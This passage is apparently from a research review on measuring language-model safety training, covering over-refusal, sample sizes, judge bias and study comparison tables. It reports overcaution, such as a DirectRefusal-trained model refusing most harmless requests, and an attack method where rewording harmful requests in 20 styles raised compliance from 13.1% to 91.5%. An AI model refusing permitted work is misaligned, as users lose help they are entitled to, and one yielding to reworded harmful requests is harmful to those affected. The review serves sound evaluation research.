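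Both studies also used the same judge in training and testing, so some of their gains may reflect the judge's biases. Wang, Yao and colleagues avoided this by using a Qwen model as the judge in training and GPT-4.1 to score the open-ended answers in testing.

Safety evaluations need to count refusals and missing answers separately. AIR-Bench, one of the tests Jia and colleagues used, measures how often a model refuses harmful requests, so a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* that VibeThinker-3B, a small reasoning model, gave a final answer to only 63.8% of AILuminate prompts, and 18.3% of those answers were unsafe. Treating the missing answers as safe would have lowered the unsafe rate to 11.7%.

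An average over several tests can hide increases in over-refusal. Wang, Wang and colleagues gave the model a tool for looking up 107 written safety rules and used reinforcement learning to teach it when to consult them. For Qwen3 4B, average over-refusal hardly changed, from 6.04% before training to 6.00% after. It fell from 19.8% to 6.0% on OR-Bench-Hard but rose on the other four tests, including XSTest, where it went from 3.2% to 7.6%. The harmless training prompts also came from OR-Bench, so the model may have learned to recognize that collection's prompts.

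Accuracy tests should count refusing a harmless question as a wrong answer. Pharmacists should also rate the advice a model gives in place of a forbidden recommendation, since an answer can obey a rule about warfarin and still suggest the wrong dose of a safer drug.

Tests of new rules should hold out complete drug pairs from training, not just new conversations about familiar pairs. In the clinical study described earlier, Abdullah and colleagues took a step in this direction by withholding 15% of the drugs in their knowledge graph from the safety training. The run-time checker should not contain the new rule during such a test, because it would enforce the rule regardless of what the model had learned.

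Researchers should also test every mode that users can select. Latif and colleagues switched Qwen3's thinking mode on and off without changing the model's weights. Thinking raised the share of unsafe final answers at all four model sizes they tested, although the rise in the largest model could have been due to chance. In the 1.7-billion-parameter model, the share rose from 31.7% to 40.8%.

### How many trials are enough

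Suppose a system has a true violation rate p. The chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of p or higher with 95% confidence, this chance must be at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

If n trials produce no violations, the violation rate is probably below 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 trials without a violation, or about 47,000 if there is one violation.

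Pharmacists could read only the answers that a separate checker flags, rather than all 30,000. If the checker catches 95% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of good answers, they would read about 600. If they confirmed no violations, the bound would be slightly weaker, at about 1 in 9,500. This bound depends on the 95% figure, so the pharmacists should estimate that figure from answers they have labelled independently.

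Comparing two systems needs a different calculation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates p₁ and p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each system needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. For 2% and 1%, this gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,300 per system. Testing both systems on the same prompts can reduce this number. If the safer system failed only on prompts where the other one also failed, about 800 would be enough.

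Detecting an interaction takes more data because it involves four uncertain rates. For the made-up rates of 4%, 3%, 3% and 1%, the same formula with four terms in the brackets and a 1-point interaction gives about 8,350 prompts per model, or 33,400 answers in total. An experiment large enough to show that the limit helps could therefore be too small to show that the limit works better with a checker.

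Several answers to one prompt give less information than the same number of answers to different prompts. Latif and colleagues sampled eight answers to each of 200 prompts. If the correlation between answers to the same prompt were 0.5, those 1,600 answers would give only about as much information as 356 independent ones (1,600 / (1 + 7 × 0.5)). They correctly accounted for this by resampling whole prompts when they calculated their margins of error. In two earlier tests of the same models, with one answer per prompt, a model trained with GRPO was 3.0 points less safe than the starting model in one test and 5.5 points safer in the other.

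Testing on more prompts doesn't reduce the variation between training runs. If the true violation rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points, comparing one run of each method gives an estimated difference between the methods with a standard error of 0.7 points, even with unlimited prompts. Five runs of each would reduce it to 0.3.

Showing that a safer model is "at least as accurate" also requires a large test, because a small one can find no statistically significant difference even when accuracy has dropped. Suppose the clinic would accept a loss of less than 1 percentage point, and both models are in fact right 80% of the time. Ruling out a larger loss with 95% confidence would take about 20,000 questions per model. If both models answered the same questions, and one was right and the other wrong on 10% of them, it would take about 6,200, still far more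 than the 198 in GPQA Diamond.

These calculations don't cover attackers who adapt. They assume that test prompts are independent and resemble the prompts the system will receive, but an attacker keeps looking for wording that works and then reuses it. Latif and colleagues reworded harmful requests in 20 styles. Qwen2.5 1.5B fulfilled 13.1% of the original requests and 91.5% of those reworded in the most effective style.

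Even an unskilled attacker benefits from repetition. If each attempt has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of success, 30,000 attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A test against attackers should therefore give skilled people full knowledge of the rules and a fixed number of attempts, then report how many forbidden requests they got the system to fulfil, noting that better attackers could succeed with more.

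### Measured effects on safety and accuracy

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured safety and reasoning before and after safety training. Each cell in the table gives the percentages before and after training. The studies used different tests, so only changes within a row are comparable.

| Method and model | Unsafe responses | Harmless requests refused | Reasoning accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
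| ThinkSafe, Qwen3 4B | 38.2 → 9.6 | 0.8 → 2.8 | 74.5 → 77.2 |
| ThinkSafe, Qwen3 0.6B | 68.4 → 40.4 | 5.2 → 6.4 | 45.0 → 44.0 |
| DirectRefusal, Qwen3 0.6B | 68.4 → 43.9 | 5.2 → 83.6 | 45.0 → 40.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 74 → 34 | Not measured | 54.5 → 55.9 |
| ESPG, VibeThinker-3B | 15.4 → 9.9 | Not measured | 93.0 → 92.5 |
| Rule look-up, Qwen3 8B | 3.4 → 1.0 | 22.7 → 4.3 | 83.2 → 80.8 |

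The first three rows come from Lee and colleagues. DirectRefusal trains a model to refuse after a fixed line of thought, without reasoning about the request. It made the small model refuse most harmless requests, while ThinkSafe achieved a similar safety gain with few such refusals. Safety training therefore doesn't have to make a model much less helpful.

Qwen3 4B became safer with ThinkSafe and scored higher on reasoning, but the reasoning gain is fragile. Its average score across four reasoning tests rose by 2.7 points, and more than half of that came from AIME 2024, where the 5.8-point rise is equivalent to fewer than two of the test's 30 problems. Accuracy on the other three tests rose by between 0.1 and 3.4 points. These results are better evidence that ThinkSafe did not harm this model's reasoning than that it improved it.

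Jia and colleagues' model, in the fourth row, also improved on both measures, with small gains on all four reasoning tests. But its safety score counts refusals of harmful requests, and they didn't test whether the model also refused more harmless ones.

Latif and colleagues' method, ESPG, makes many slightly altered copies of a model and moves the model's weights towards the copies that earn more reward, while keeping them close to their starting values. The trained model answered one fewer mathematics problem out of 200 than the original. Latif and colleagues ran the training only once, used the same judge for training and testing, and acknowledge that over-refusal still needs a proper test.

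Both figures in the last row are for Qwen3 8B with access to the written rules. Before training, the model often looked up a rule and then refused a harmless request. Training greatly reduced these refusals but lowered average reasoning accuracy by 2.4 points. Accuracy also fell at the other two sizes tested, by 1.1 and 1.9 points. Wang, Wang and colleagues conclude that their results do not support the idea that safety reasoning improves general reasoning.

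None of these methods used a logical formula, and their checkers were mostly other language models. But one result from Lee and colleagues applies to any filter, including a logical one. Suppose a checker accepts a share α of a model's answers to harmless questions. If A is the accuracy of all the answers, A₊ that of the accepted ones and A₋ that of the rejected ones, then

A = αA₊ + (1 − α)A₋, so A₊ − A = (1 − α)(A₊ − A₋).

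If the checker accepts a fraction α of the model's answers to harmless questions, filtering can change their accuracy by at most 1 − α, because accuracy lies between 0 and 1. For example, if it accepts 98% of the answers, the accuracy of the training examples is within 2 percentage points of the model's original accuracy. The trained model may still do worse, because it can imitate the examples badly or become too cautious from its training on harmful prompts.

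### Evidence from deployed models

When developers release a model, they often publish a system card, a report on its abilities and safety. To show whether the combination makes the model safer and more accurate, a card would need scores for versions without the written rules, without the limit on harm and without the run-time check. A score for the finished product mixes all their effects. Latif and colleagues found that three commercial models gave unsafe final answers to only 2.5% to 5.5% of their prompts, but outsiders can't tell how much of that result came from training and how much from filters.

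Among the studies covered here, OpenAI's paper on rule-based rewards comes closest to such an ablation from a developer, but it does not test a limit on harm.

The Allen Institute for AI released checkpoints from each training stage of its open model OLMo 3, which allows safety to be compared across stages. On SORRY-Bench, Latif and colleagues measured unsafe answers in 39.0% of cases for the pretrained model, 3.0% after instruction tuning and 3.9% for the final chat version. On AILuminate, the rate rose from 4.8% after instruction tuning to 9.8% for the final version. Later training therefore reversed some of the safety gain from instruction tuning. Because the stages used different data as well as different methods, the comparison can't identify the cause of the decline.

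Data from real use could fill some of these gaps. A developer could keep the run-time check on for everyone and randomly assign conversations to two differently trained models. The developer would log each draft before the check could block it, so pharmacists could compare how many violations each model wrote without exposing patients to the ones the check caught. The pharmacists would also have to read a random sample of unflagged answers to look for violations the check missed.

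Even a popular assistant would need weeks or months to collect enough relevant conversations. If it has a million conversations a day and one in 5,000 involves a warfarin patient who wants pain relief, 200 a day are relevant. Collecting 2,300 for each of two models would take 23 days, and collecting 30,000 for a single system would take 150 days.

Incident reports are less suitable for measuring how often a model breaks a rule. Ten reports could come from a thousand relevant conversations or from ten million, and most patients would never learn that an answer broke a rule. But reports can reveal wording that the test set lacks, such as a regional brand name, and they show how much harm a violation caused.

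No study has yet compared a checker's labels with people's labels under both kinds of optimisation. The table below shows which requirements the main studies meet in their main results. "Partly" marks a weaker version of the requirement, such as a simulator that tests the same rules used in training. None of these results includes a retest after further tuning on unrelated data.

| Study | Signal varied alone | Optimisation varied alone | Independent judge | Over-refusal measured | Accuracy measured | New rules tested |
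|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving plans, Yang and colleagues | No | No | Partly | No | No | No |
| SafeNet, Wang and colleagues | No | No | No | No | No | Partly |
| Clinical advice, Abdullah and colleagues | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Rule-based rewards, Mu and colleagues | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Faulty checkers, Arunkumar and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Yes |
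| Safe RLHF, Dai and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Agent-C, Kamath and colleagues | No | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| AIR, Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Reinforcement learning, Jia and colleagues | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ThinkSafe, Lee and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Rule look-up, Wang and colleagues | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
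| ESPG, Latif and colleagues | No | Yes | No | No | Yes | No |
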